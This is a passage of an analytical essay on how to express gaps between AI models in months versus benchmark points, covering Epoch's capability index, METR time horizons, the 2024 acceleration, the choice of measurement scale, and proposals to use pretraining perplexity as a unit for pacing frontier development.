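The extreme case in the other direction is a curve that goes to infinity on a finite date. Suppose a score equals 100 divided by the number of months left until that date. With a year to go, the leader is at 8.3 and a follower six months behind is at 5.6. With one month to go, the leader is at 100 and the follower at 14.3. On the date itself, the leader's score is infinite and the follower's is 16.7. The gap becomes infinite for any fixed delay, even one of a few days. The ratio between the scores also grows without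 limit, whereas exponential growth keeps it constant.

No real capability can become infinite, so such a curve could only describe a period of very rapid acceleration that eventually stops. METR fitted a curve of this type, a hyperbola, to the same models from 2019 to March 2025, and the fit was much worse than the exponential's.

### If the gap stays fixed instead

A follower could also stay the same number of points behind, but only if it changes speed on the same day as the leader, for example because both draw on the same published research. Acceleration then shortens the time lag. A 7-point gap is 14 months at 6 points a year and 6 months at 14 points a year.

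| | Frontier speeds up from 6 to 14 points a year | Frontier slows down from 14 to 6 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Delay stays at six months | Gap grows from 3 points to 7 | Gap shrinks from 7 points to 3 |
| Gap stays at 7 points | Time lag shrinks from 14 months to 6 | Time lag grows from 6 months to 14 |

With a fixed gap of 7 points, the lag takes longer to adjust after the slowdown than after the speed-up. It reaches its new value once the leader has covered the last 7 points entirely at the new pace, which takes six months after the speed-up and 14 months after the slowdown. If the frontier stopped altogether, a follower that stopped with it would fall another month behind every month, while a follower with a six-month delay would catch up within six months.

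The 8-point gap between open-weight and closed models in early 2026 is a little larger than the one in the table. Epoch compares it to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. At 6 points a year, the frontier would have taken 16 months to advance 8 points.

When the frontier's pace changes, a lead cannot stay fixed in both months and points, and it can even shrink in months while growing in points. Suppose a lead falls from six months to four while the frontier speeds up from 6 points a year to 14. The lead is a third shorter in months, but once the new pace has lasted four months, the gap has grown from 3 points to 4.7. At that pace, the lead would have to fall below 2.6 months for the gap to be smaller than 3 points. Readers therefore need to know the frontier's pace, as well as the change in months, to tell whether the follower has come closer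 in capability.

When two groups both start growing faster but the percentage gap between them stays the same, the gap in years shrinks. Sicherl (1987) worked out this relation for economic statistics in *A New Measure of Disparities in Development*, which added a horizontal comparison, in years, to the usual vertical comparison of levels.

Sicherl's main example is the hourly pay of men and women in Finnish manufacturing, adjusted for inflation:

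| | 1969 | 1976 | 1981 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's hourly wage (1970 prices) | 5.24 | 7.37 | 7.38 |
| Women's hourly wage (1970 prices) | 3.66 | 5.37 | 5.63 |
| Difference | 1.58 | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| Men's wage above women's | 43% | 37% | 31% |
| Women's lag behind men | 11 years | 7 years | 11 years |

Men's real wages grew by about 5% a year from 1968 to 1976, then barely changed. During the fast growth, the wage gap widened in money terms, but women's lag fell from 11 years to seven. When growth stalled, women gained on men in both money and percentage terms, but their lag rose back to 11 years. In 1981 women earned what men had earned in 1970, just before men's pay rose quickly. Someone who looked only at the lag would have concluded that women's relative position had worsened after 1976, even though the wage gap had narrowed.

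### When only one side changes speed

Sicherl also distinguishes the time lag from the catch-up time, which depends on the follower's future speed. Women's wages in Finland were growing by about 1.3% a year at the end of the period. By Sicherl's formula, they would take about 21 years at that rate to reach the men's wage of 1981, although the time lag was only 11 years.

The difference is clearest when the leader speeds up and the follower never does. For example, a leader and a follower might both gain one point a month, with the leader three months ahead. The leader then triples its speed, perhaps because its own models have begun to do much of the research, while the follower still gains one point a month.

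| Months after the leader triples its speed | Gap | Time lag | Catch-up time at the follower's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 points | 3 months | 3 months |
| 3 | 9 points | 3 months | 9 months |
| 6 | 15 points | 5 months | 15 months |
| 12 | 27 points | 9 months | 27 months |

Six months after the leader sped up, it has gained 18 points and the follower 6, so the gap has grown from 3 points to 15. The follower is now 3 points above the leader's score at the time of the change. The leader reached that level one month after the change, so the time lag is five months. At one point a month, the follower needs 15 months to reach the leader's present score.

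The time lag stays the same for the first three months because the follower is still working through scores that the leader reached at the old speed, and it reaches each one three months after the leader did. Over the same period, the gap and the catch-up time both triple. After that, the lag grows by two thirds of a month every month, while the catch-up time grows by two months. A government that tracked only the lag would see no change for three months, and then a somewhat growing lead.

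If the follower triples its speed and the leader doesn't, the lag overstates how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present score. On the day of the change the follower is still three months behind, but it will reach that score in one month and overtake the leader two weeks later.

For the first three months after the leader speeds up, a follower that will copy the speed-up after its usual three-month delay has the same scores as one that never will, so we can't distinguish them by their scores. At the end of the third month, both are 9 points and three months behind. A follower that then also triples its speed will reach the leader's score at that point in three more months, while one that doesn't will need nine.

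## How fast the frontier moves, and which rate to use

Published estimates of the frontier's rate of progress on Epoch's index range from 6 to 15 points a year, depending on the years they cover. One estimate for Anthropic's models alone, on Anthropic's own version of the index, is 67 points a year. The frontier did speed up in 2024, but some of the spread comes from the start and end dates analysts chose for their trend lines.

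### The break in 2024

Epoch AI first found an acceleration in scores through December 2025. The top score had risen by about 15 points a year over the last two years, almost twice the rate of about 8 points a year over the two before, and the change came in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch noted that both changes roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and with the labs' growing use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

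April seems too early for that explanation, since OpenAI didn't release the first reasoning models until September. One possible reason is that the fitted line can bend but not jump. If scores jump suddenly, the line has to start rising beforehand to meet the later scores, so it tends to put the break too early.

Epoch AI's next analysis, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), allows for a jump. It compares eight curves on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index made from WeirdML. The curves range from a single straight line, the slowest, to a hyperbola, the fastest. Between them are a line with one bend, several smoothly accelerating curves, and a pair of separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest.

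A more flexible curve nearly always fits the past better, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted scores they had not been fitted to. It fitted each curve to the data up to some date, measured how far off its predictions were over the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process. It also repeated the comparison on four versions of the data. One assumed steady progress between records, so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

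On three of the four measures, progress had clearly sped up, and the pair of separate lines did best overall. Reasoning models started higher than the others and then improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch suggests this is because WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

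The three measures that sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch warns that other skills may not have accelerated as much. A gap in, say, legal judgment could need a different rate, and nobody has measured that rate over a long enough period.

Epoch also couldn't tell which kind of acceleration had occurred, because on any one measure several other curves predicted about as well as the two lines. Over six months such curves hardly differ. Suppose one forecast has the frontier gaining a steady 14 points a year, and another starts at the same rate but has it rise by 4 points a year each year. After six months the second forecast is only half a point higher, far too little to detect. After two years it is 8 points higher, as much as the gap between open-weight and closed models in early 2026.

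The rates of 14 and 6 points a year come from Epoch AI's September 2026 update, which still fits two separate lines, one through the 13 reasoning models that set records and the other through 10 earlier record-setters, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The rate for the earlier models is lower than the 8 points a year in the first analysis, probably because the line now starts at GPT-4, which leaves out the large rise from GPT-3.5 but keeps the slow year that followed. In the first analysis, GPT-3.5 scored 118.6 in March 2022 and GPT-4 scored 125.8 a year later, but the top score rose by less than a point over the next year.

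Since the first reasoning models, the frontier has advanced at a steady rate of just under 15 points a year. It gained 13.4 points in the 11 months from o1-mini to GPT-5, and 12.5 points in the 10 months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.

### Where the index has gone since

Epoch also extended the reasoning line past its last data point, with a band that should contain the next record-setting model nine times out of ten. For December 3, 2026, the line is at 168.8 and the band runs from 165.2 to 175.0.

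The frontier first fell behind this line and then overtook it. At the end of August, Claude Fable 5 still led with 162.5, 2.7 points below the line, or a little over two months of progress. By October 23, according to Mantell and Stewart, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared the lead at 169, nearly 2 points above it. Neither model is in Epoch's September 1 table, so both probably came out between then and October 23. The line was lower during that period, which would put them 2 to 4 points above it at release. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 and came out publicly on October 13, when the line was at 166.8.

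All of these scores are well inside the band, and they have changed since Epoch first published them. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 instead of 169, and Claude Fable 5.1 164 instead of 166. At 166, Astra would have been within about a point of the line. The line also comes from the September version of the index, so comparing October's scores with it is slightly unfair. We can say only that the frontier was on the line or slightly above it.

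Lee also splits Astra's score by subject. Astra scores 170 in mathematics, a record, but only 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. The leading model and the frontier's rate of progress can therefore differ by subject.

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra took the top two places on Epoch's index in November, according to Hong (2026), *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* If October's scores still hold, both must score at least 169, while the line is at 168.3 in the third week of November, so the frontier is again on or above the line. On a different index, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2 and 5 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra. That index's points differ in size from Epoch's, so dividing the 5-point gap by 14 points a year would not convert it into time.

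### Stating a jump in years

A single release can also beat the trend by a large amount, and then people want to know how much time it saved. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history and future of technology, has a standard way to answer this. It fits a trend to the progress before the jump and asks how many years that trend would have needed to reach the new level:

time ahead of trend = (new score − score expected on that date) ÷ earlier rate

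In 2020 AI Impacts listed ten events in the history of technology, including the first nuclear weapons, that each brought more than a hundred years of progress at once. AI Impacts also used slope conversion, but it compared each advance with the earlier trend instead of comparing a follower with a leader. It always used the rate from before the jump.

The choice of rate matters whenever a jump also starts a faster trend. The first reasoning models appeared on a line 4.7 points above the older one. That jump equals about nine months of progress at the old rate of 6 points a year, but only four months at the new rate of 14. AI Impacts' convention gives nine months, which is the right figure for how surprising the jump was. The four-month figure is the right one for how long the frontier now takes to gain that much.

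### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's launch of Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, prompted the best-documented recent argument about a jump in capabilities. Anthropic measured the model on its own version of Epoch's index. *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on Anthropic's documentation, describes this version as Epoch's method applied to about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few results connect the internal tests to the public ones, so scores on the two indexes aren't directly comparable.

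In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line through eight of its earlier models, ending with Opus 4.6, and got a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, which by AI Impacts' method is about five months ahead of trend. Opus 4.6 had come out two months before Mythos Preview, so if Opus 4.6 was on the line, Anthropic had made about seven months of progress in two. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reads Anthropic's chart as about six months of progress in two.

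Anthropic also asked how much steeper its own trend had become, and the answer depended heavily on where it put the bend:

| Bend placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The second ratio is based on very little data. Mythos Preview is the only new model after a bend at Opus 4.6, and the two launched just two months apart. A rate over so short a period is very sensitive to the launch date. If Opus 4.6 was on the older line, Mythos Preview gained about 8 points on it in two months, a rate of 48 points a year. Had Anthropic launched the same model a month later, the rate would have been 32 points a year. A figure of "five months ahead of trend" is less sensitive, because a month's delay would only have reduced it to four months.

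Anthropic attributed the jump to its human researchers rather than to AI doing the research, although it gave no details. In an informal poll, its staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic cautioned against relying on such quick guesses. Even a true fourfold gain would not quadruple the pace of progress, because research also needs computing power. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take something like a 40-fold gain in productivity.

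Todd reaches the same conclusion with different numbers. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, thinks the true gain from Mythos Preview was about 1.6 times. Todd estimates that this would speed up progress by only about 1.2 times, while the jump would require a speed-up of about three times. Mythos Preview also can't have helped much with its own development. The best released model before it was Opus 4.6, which Anthropic's researchers thought made them about twice as productive.

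Todd thinks two other explanations are more likely. First, the jump might be a fluke, or partly Anthropic catching up after lagging on the index. Second, Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of computing power for training, which brings future progress forward but is hard to repeat. Mythos Preview cost users about five times as much as earlier models, which suggests it is about five times as large.

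The case for catching up is stronger on Epoch's scale. Outside estimates put Mythos Preview at about 161 there, and Todd was told that even this was slightly too high. Epoch's trend line for the whole frontier was at 159.5 that day, so the model was at most 1.5 points, or about six weeks, ahead of it. Todd suspects that the two indexes differ because Anthropic's contains more programming and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own. A reader of Todd's essay objected that the estimate of 161 is a conversion of Anthropic's scores, so both results come from the same data. If so, much of the disagreement is about whether to compare the model with Anthropic's own trend, which puts it five months ahead, or with the industry's, which puts it six weeks ahead.

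Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which scored only 1.0 point above the old line, or less than a month ahead of it. Anthropic considered that gap within the normal error. The result is only weak evidence against a lasting change of pace across all Anthropic's models, because Opus 4.7 was a cheaper model and Mythos Preview was too new to have helped much in developing it. Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's next record-setter in Epoch's table, came out in June and scored only half a point above Epoch's line.

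### A second acceleration?

In November 2026 METR published a much stronger finding about Anthropic. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, and converts this into a pace 1.7 times what it would be without AI's help. Anthropic's argument in April concerned one model, so both views can be right, but by the autumn METR no longer considered AI-driven research a minor factor.

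Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

Epoch's public scores do show Anthropic speeding up. Its best score rose about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus, at the end of February 2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, at the end of September 2025, and then about 22 points a year until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. That is 1.7 times as fast, close to the middle of METR's range. But Sonnet 4.5 was 3 points below the frontier when it came out, and Fable 5 set a new record. Some of Anthropic's extra speed therefore came from catching up, which doesn't make the frontier itself move faster.

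This is why Anthropic's pace can nearly double while Epoch's trend line stays straight. A model also can't appear in the public index until somebody releases or tests it, so a recent acceleration inside a company would show up there late. Anyone converting a gap between Anthropic and another company into time might reasonably use Anthropic's own rate. For the gap between open-weight models and the frontier as a whole, the public scores don't support doubling the rate of 14 points a year.

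In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) objects to extending benchmark trends at all. Naam used an ECI-based estimate of 26.7 hours for the length of task the best models could complete 80% of the time on September 1. OpenAI's data on its own researchers' use of AI implied about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter, and Google's implied about 9 minutes. From June to October, OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the forecasts Naam examined.

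Naam's argument uses little or no Anthropic data, so it doesn't refute METR's finding, but it does suggest that a given ECI gap may matter less in everyday research than the benchmarks imply. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the source of the company's figures, tracks a version of the ECI alongside measures such as the number of experiments researchers run. Better tests may not settle the matter soon. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

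### Past, current and forecast rates

An older case shows how much the choice of rate can matter, since what happened next is already known. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model without reasoning, on December 26, 2024. In Epoch's September table it scores 133.12, which was the best open-weight score at the time. OpenAI's o1 was at the frontier with 142.67, so the capability gap was 9.55 points. Four rates turn that gap into four different lengths of time:

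| Rate | Points a year | Months for 9.55 points |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier's actual pace since it passed DeepSeek-V3's score | 33 | 3.4 |
| Trend for reasoning models | 14 | 8.2 |
| Trend for models without reasoning | 6 | 19 |
| Pace at which open-weight models went on to close the gap | 17 | 6.9 |

The past rate is right for the time lag. The frontier passed DeepSeek-V3's score on September 12, 2024, with OpenAI's first reasoning models, so it covered the 9.55 points in three and a half months. That is a rate of 33 points a year, which appears in no trend line. It is so high because the lag happened to span both the jump to reasoning models and the step up to o1. An analyst who wants the time lag should therefore look up the date the leader passed the follower's score, if it is on record. If only trends are available, the analyst should use the one for the period when the leader was at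 the follower's present level, even if the leader has changed speed since.

The current rate is the better choice for estimating the effect of a delay now. A laboratory deciding whether to hold back a model for a month, or a government deciding whether to adopt a rule that delays a rival by three months, needs to know how far the frontier will move in that time. Old rates are irrelevant to this if progress has sped up. But the current rate needs to be measured over a long enough window. From GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 to Fable 5 in June 2026, the frontier advanced at 18 points a year. Extending the window to the end of August, after a summer without new records, lowers the rate to below 14. Epoch's fitted line is much less sensitive to where the window ends, but it is slow to show a real change.

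Estimating catch-up time requires a forecast of the follower's pace. After DeepSeek-V3's release, open-weight models took 6.9 months to pass o1's score. Dividing the gap by the old trend of 6 points a year would have predicted 19 months, because that trend did not account for open-weight models also making the jump to reasoning. The trend for reasoning models would have given a much closer estimate of 8.2 months, but hardly anyone could have known that trend in December 2024, when reasoning models had existed for just over three months.

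Predicting how many points today's lead will amount to later, if it stays the same in months, requires a forecast of the leader's rate. The uncertainty about a second acceleration matters most here. From March 2024 to October 2025, the frontier advanced by about 15 points a year. If it keeps to Epoch's line, a four-month lead a year from now will still be about 5 points. If the whole frontier instead moves at METR's central estimate for Anthropic, which is twice the 2024–2025 rate, the same lead would be 10 points. At the ends of METR's range, it would be 6.5 and 15 points.

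Forecasts like these can also change quickly. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of Lifland and colleagues, gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. After METR's assessment, all of them thought it likely to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. A lead converted into time using August's forecast rate would have needed recalculating in November, even if neither the leader nor the follower had released anything in between.

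## Whether a capability gap has a size apart from the scale

Anyone who uses a rate in points a year assumes that a point is worth as much at 130 as at 160. Benchmark results give only weak support for this assumption, because they show which of two models is better much more reliably than they show by how much. Another scale could rank the models in the same order but space them differently. The capability gap would then have a different size, and progress that sped up on the first scale might slow down on the second. The time lag found by look-up would be the same on both scales.

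Lizka (2026) argues in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that slopes, speed-ups and extended trends on AI charts reveal nothing real unless the scores have natural units, and that most scores don't. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares the problem to measuring temperature. A rise from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius is half as large as a rise from 100 to 120, and it is still half as large in Fahrenheit. A scale on which such comparisons hold is called an interval scale, and Lewis argues that nobody has one for AI capability.

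### What survives a change of scale

An order-preserving rescaling replaces every score x with g(x), where g is any function that gives higher results for higher scores, such as the logarithm.

The look-up finds T, the earliest date with F(T) ≥ f(t). Because g keeps the order,

g(F(T)) ≥ g(f(t)) exactly when F(T) ≥ f(t)

The same date therefore passes the test on both scales, and the lag t − T doesn't change. The catch-up time doesn't change either, because it also depends only on when one score reaches another. The argument also covers Epoch's 5% rule, which depends only on which model scored higher in each resample. It doesn't cover Epoch's comparison of the United States and China, which treated models within one point of each other as equal and so requires a point to have a definite size.

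The capability gap becomes g(F(t)) − g(f(t)), which can be any positive number, depending on g. For a smooth frontier, calculus gives the rate and the acceleration on the new scale:

new rate = g′(F) × F′

new acceleration = g′(F) × F″ + g″(F) × (F′)²

F′ is the old rate and F″ is the old acceleration. The term with g″ is negative if the new scale squeezes high scores together, and it can outweigh a positive F″, turning an acceleration into a slowdown. This can't happen with a change like Celsius to Fahrenheit, because g″ is zero when the whole scale is stretched evenly. Slope conversion also gives the same time gap after an even stretch, because the capability gap and the rate grow by the same factor.

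Suppose the longest task the leader can manage goes from 1 hour to 3, 6 and then 10 hours in successive years, and the follower is always one year behind.

| Year | Leader | Follower | Gap in hours | Gap in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 hours | 1 hour | 2 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 6 hours | 3 hours | 3 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 10 hours | 6 hours | 4 | 0.74 |

Because the lag is always one year, each gap equals what the leader gained that year. Measured in hours, the leader's yearly gains and its lead are both growing, but measured in doublings, which is the logarithmic scale, both are shrinking.

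Scoring each capability level by the date the frontier first reached it produces a scale on which the frontier never accelerates. If the frontier rises smoothly, this is an order-preserving rescaling like any other. On this scale, the frontier advances by exactly one month per month, and the capability gap between two models equals the time lag between them. Anyone who says progress has accelerated therefore needs a reason to prefer another scale.

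### How much of the 2024 acceleration is in the tests

The apparent size of a gap in METR's time horizons depends heavily on the scale. Lewis cites horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Claude Opus 4.6. In minutes, the gap between them is larger than all the progress from the beginning of computing up to Opus 4.5. In doublings, it is 1.3, a good step but not a historic one. Lewis also plotted the share of METR's tasks that each model completed. Each additional 6 percentage points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon, so a fairly straight line in the share of tasks becomes an exponential curve in minutes.

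Most people would find the reading in minutes absurd, and Lewis counts that against it. But Lewis allows that this intuition could be wrong, because people may perceive capability roughly as they perceive brightness and loudness, on a logarithmic scale, while the real quantity grows exponentially.

Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in the logarithm of METR's time horizon. On that scale, a horizon that doubles every six months is steady progress, although in minutes it is always accelerating. Epoch notes that an exponential curve on the log scale is a double exponential in minutes, with a doubling time that keeps getting shorter. The 2024 acceleration was 90% on the ECI and 40% on METR's measure, and there is no way to say which figure is right without choosing a scale.

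The ECI's spacing between models comes from Epoch's assumption that every benchmark follows an S-curve of the same basic shape. Lewis points out that other shapes can fit the data just as well and would space the models differently. If each benchmark could have its own shape, the data would determine only the models' order. The choice of shape matters less for the overall pattern, because ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, than for short distances, such as the one between two neighboring releases.

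A more serious worry is that people choose benchmarks to suit the models they have. Many new tests appeared from 2024 onward, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Lewis finds that these tests separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones do. METR's collection has a similar divide. Its easiest quarter is mainly very short tasks, and progress speeds up at about the point where models finish those and move on to longer ones. The tests might therefore be causing the acceleration on both measures. If so, one acceleration wouldn't confirm the other.

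Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. It fits the lack of acceleration on WeirdML, which separates models less sharply, but Epoch's own explanation fits that result too. Reasoning models may well have sped up progress, but the size of the speed-up is much less certain than a figure like 90% suggests.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro on two scales

In spring 2026, CAISI and Epoch both scored DeepSeek V4 Pro and several American models. On CAISI's scale it was 460 points below GPT-5.5, the best model CAISI tested. On Epoch's it was 12.5 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, which was then at the frontier. These two numbers can't be compared. Four models that appear on both scales show that no fixed exchange rate would help:

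| | CAISI score | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 | 158.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 | 155.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 | 149.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 | 149.3 |

One ECI point corresponds to 35 CAISI points between DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.6, and to 71 between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.6 is closer to DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's scale, but closer to GPT-5.5 on Epoch's ECI. The margins of error are wide enough that this reversal could be due to chance, but the scales could still differ in this way even if their scores were perfectly precise. On both scales, GPT-5.5 is further above DeepSeek V4 Pro than Opus 4.6 is. This must be true on any scale with the same ranking, because the larger distance contains the smaller one.

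The time lags match much better. CAISI matched DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5, which was about eight months older. In Epoch AI's table, DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 0.8 points below GPT-5, the first model to pass its level. GPT-5 came out on August 7, 2025, and DeepSeek V4 Pro on April 24, 2026, so the lag based on Epoch AI's table is 8.5 months.

The proof guarantees such agreement only between scales that rank the models in the same order. CAISI and Epoch use different tests, so their rankings can differ. They do differ on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, although the two models' scores are very close on Epoch's scale. This doesn't affect the lag, because the lag depends on where the follower ranks among the models that set records, and GPT-5.4 mini never set one.

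DeepSeek V4 Pro's place on Epoch's scale is quite uncertain, with a 90% interval from 147.5 to 151.2. With the other scores held fixed, the look-up gives a gap of 10.4 months at the bottom of that interval and 5.2 at the top, so the close match at eight months is partly luck. A larger change in ranking shifts the estimate more, as when DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks put the model level with American models only two months old.

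### Units with a meaning of their own

The size of a gap would be less arbitrary if its unit meant something outside the index, as seconds do in running. Someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 meters is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, and people can understand that comparison without a statistical model.

CAISI's 460 points mean about 14 times the odds of solving a task. Chess ratings work the same way, and Lewis accepts that they measure something real. If a player's strength doubles, so do the odds of beating any given opponent. Being good at chess more or less means winning games, but answering benchmark questions isn't quite what people mean by being good at programming. If one model outscores another in 99.9% of programming contests, its odds of winning are about 1,000 to 1, but it isn't a thousand times better at programming. Odds also depend on how much luck the contest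 allows, which is why the stronger side wins more reliably in tennis than in football.

Human task length is measured in hours, which are familiar and have a true zero, but the length of a task depends on who does it. Lewis notes that METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast on tasks from METR's work as the people it hires to be timed. If METR timed people who were ten times as fast at everything, every gap in hours would shrink by a factor of ten, while gaps in doublings would stay the same. If their speed advantage were larger on long tasks than on short ones, gaps in doublings would change too.

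Lewis suspects that the exponential growth in horizons reflects how people work. The time a person needs may rise exponentially as a task gets harder, so a model that can do steadily harder tasks would appear to improve exponentially when measured in hours. Studies of how long people take to answer test questions support this, since they usually find that ability and difficulty act as multipliers on time.

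A capability gap can be measured by how much more computing power a follower would need, with its present methods, to match the leader's result. This measure depends only on whether one score reaches another, so in principle it stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of scores. Ho and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a laboratory whose methods are eight months out of date would need about 3.3 times as much computing power as an up-to-date one. The estimate comes from a statistical fit to capability scores, so in practice the choice of scale still affects it.

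The computing power that developers used is a poor substitute, because better methods have made up for smaller training runs. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including ones that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Two American state laws begin to treat a model as a frontier model at that threshold, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

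Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad. The amount customers will pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth to them, though not how much more capable the model is. But that value also depends on products, habits and competitors, so it can change while the model stays the same.

### Perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a unit that doesn't depend on benchmarks. A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its loss is an average over a long text, and perplexity is another way to write the same number:

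loss = average of −log(probability given to the piece that came next)

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 4 means the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Developers usually measure it after pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22 that developers should compare their models by perplexity and base shared safety standards on it. Pachocki proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman extended the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin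 (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that laboratories would have to demonstrate safeguards before each increase in capability, with perplexity as the suggested measure.

Perplexity is attractive as a unit because it covers a wide range of abilities in one number and doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as a benchmark does. But it has no built-in connection to human ability, so a limit defined relative to people would need other evidence about what models at a given perplexity can do.

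Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The one that matters most for measuring gaps is that it misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives the figures, with capability on Anthropic's version of the ECI:

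| | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also attributes this difference largely to reinforcement learning. Similarly, three Claude Sonnet models all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 in capability.

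GPT-4.5 is the more troubling case, because it is ahead of o3 in loss but 12 points behind in capability. Perplexity therefore puts models in a different order from the capability index, not just at different spacing, so even a look-up can give different lags on the two measures. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

Kaplan's other two objections concern what laboratories would do under a limit. They could make their loss look worse with almost no harm to their business, because customers don't choose a model by its loss, whereas a lower capability score usually means a worse product. They would also have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track capability after training, which again requires knowing how much a point on the index represents.

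Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of gaming. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite. They expect auditors to notice such crude gaming, and they favor the proposal despite its faults.

They also list four difficulties that Pachocki had acknowledged. One is that nobody knows the lowest loss a model can reach. This floor is above zero because some of any text is unpredictable. The size of every improvement depends on where the floor is. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, OpenAI's loss fell by 0.028. From GPT-6.2 Astra to an unreleased model in November 2026, it fell by 0.029, from 0.761 to 0.732. If the floor were zero, the earlier step would have removed 3% of the loss that could still be removed, and the later one 4%. If the floor were 0.7,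 the figures would be 14% and 48%.

Perplexity can't yet measure the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic. Citing Kaplan's article, Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the heights of the two companies' published curves aren't comparable because each company used its own data and units. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily provide a shared dataset.

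Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss on OpenAI's curve fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. According to 机器之心, METR found no acceleration of similar size in Epoch's index, the ECI. An analyst with only the loss data would therefore conclude that progress sped up far more in 2026 than the ECI suggests.

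### Months of learning

Education researchers have long converted test scores into time. They often divide the extra points gained by pupils in a teaching program by the points pupils normally gain in a month, and report the result as "months of learning". This is slope conversion. Older pupils usually gain fewer points a year than younger ones, so the same extra points convert to more months for older pupils.

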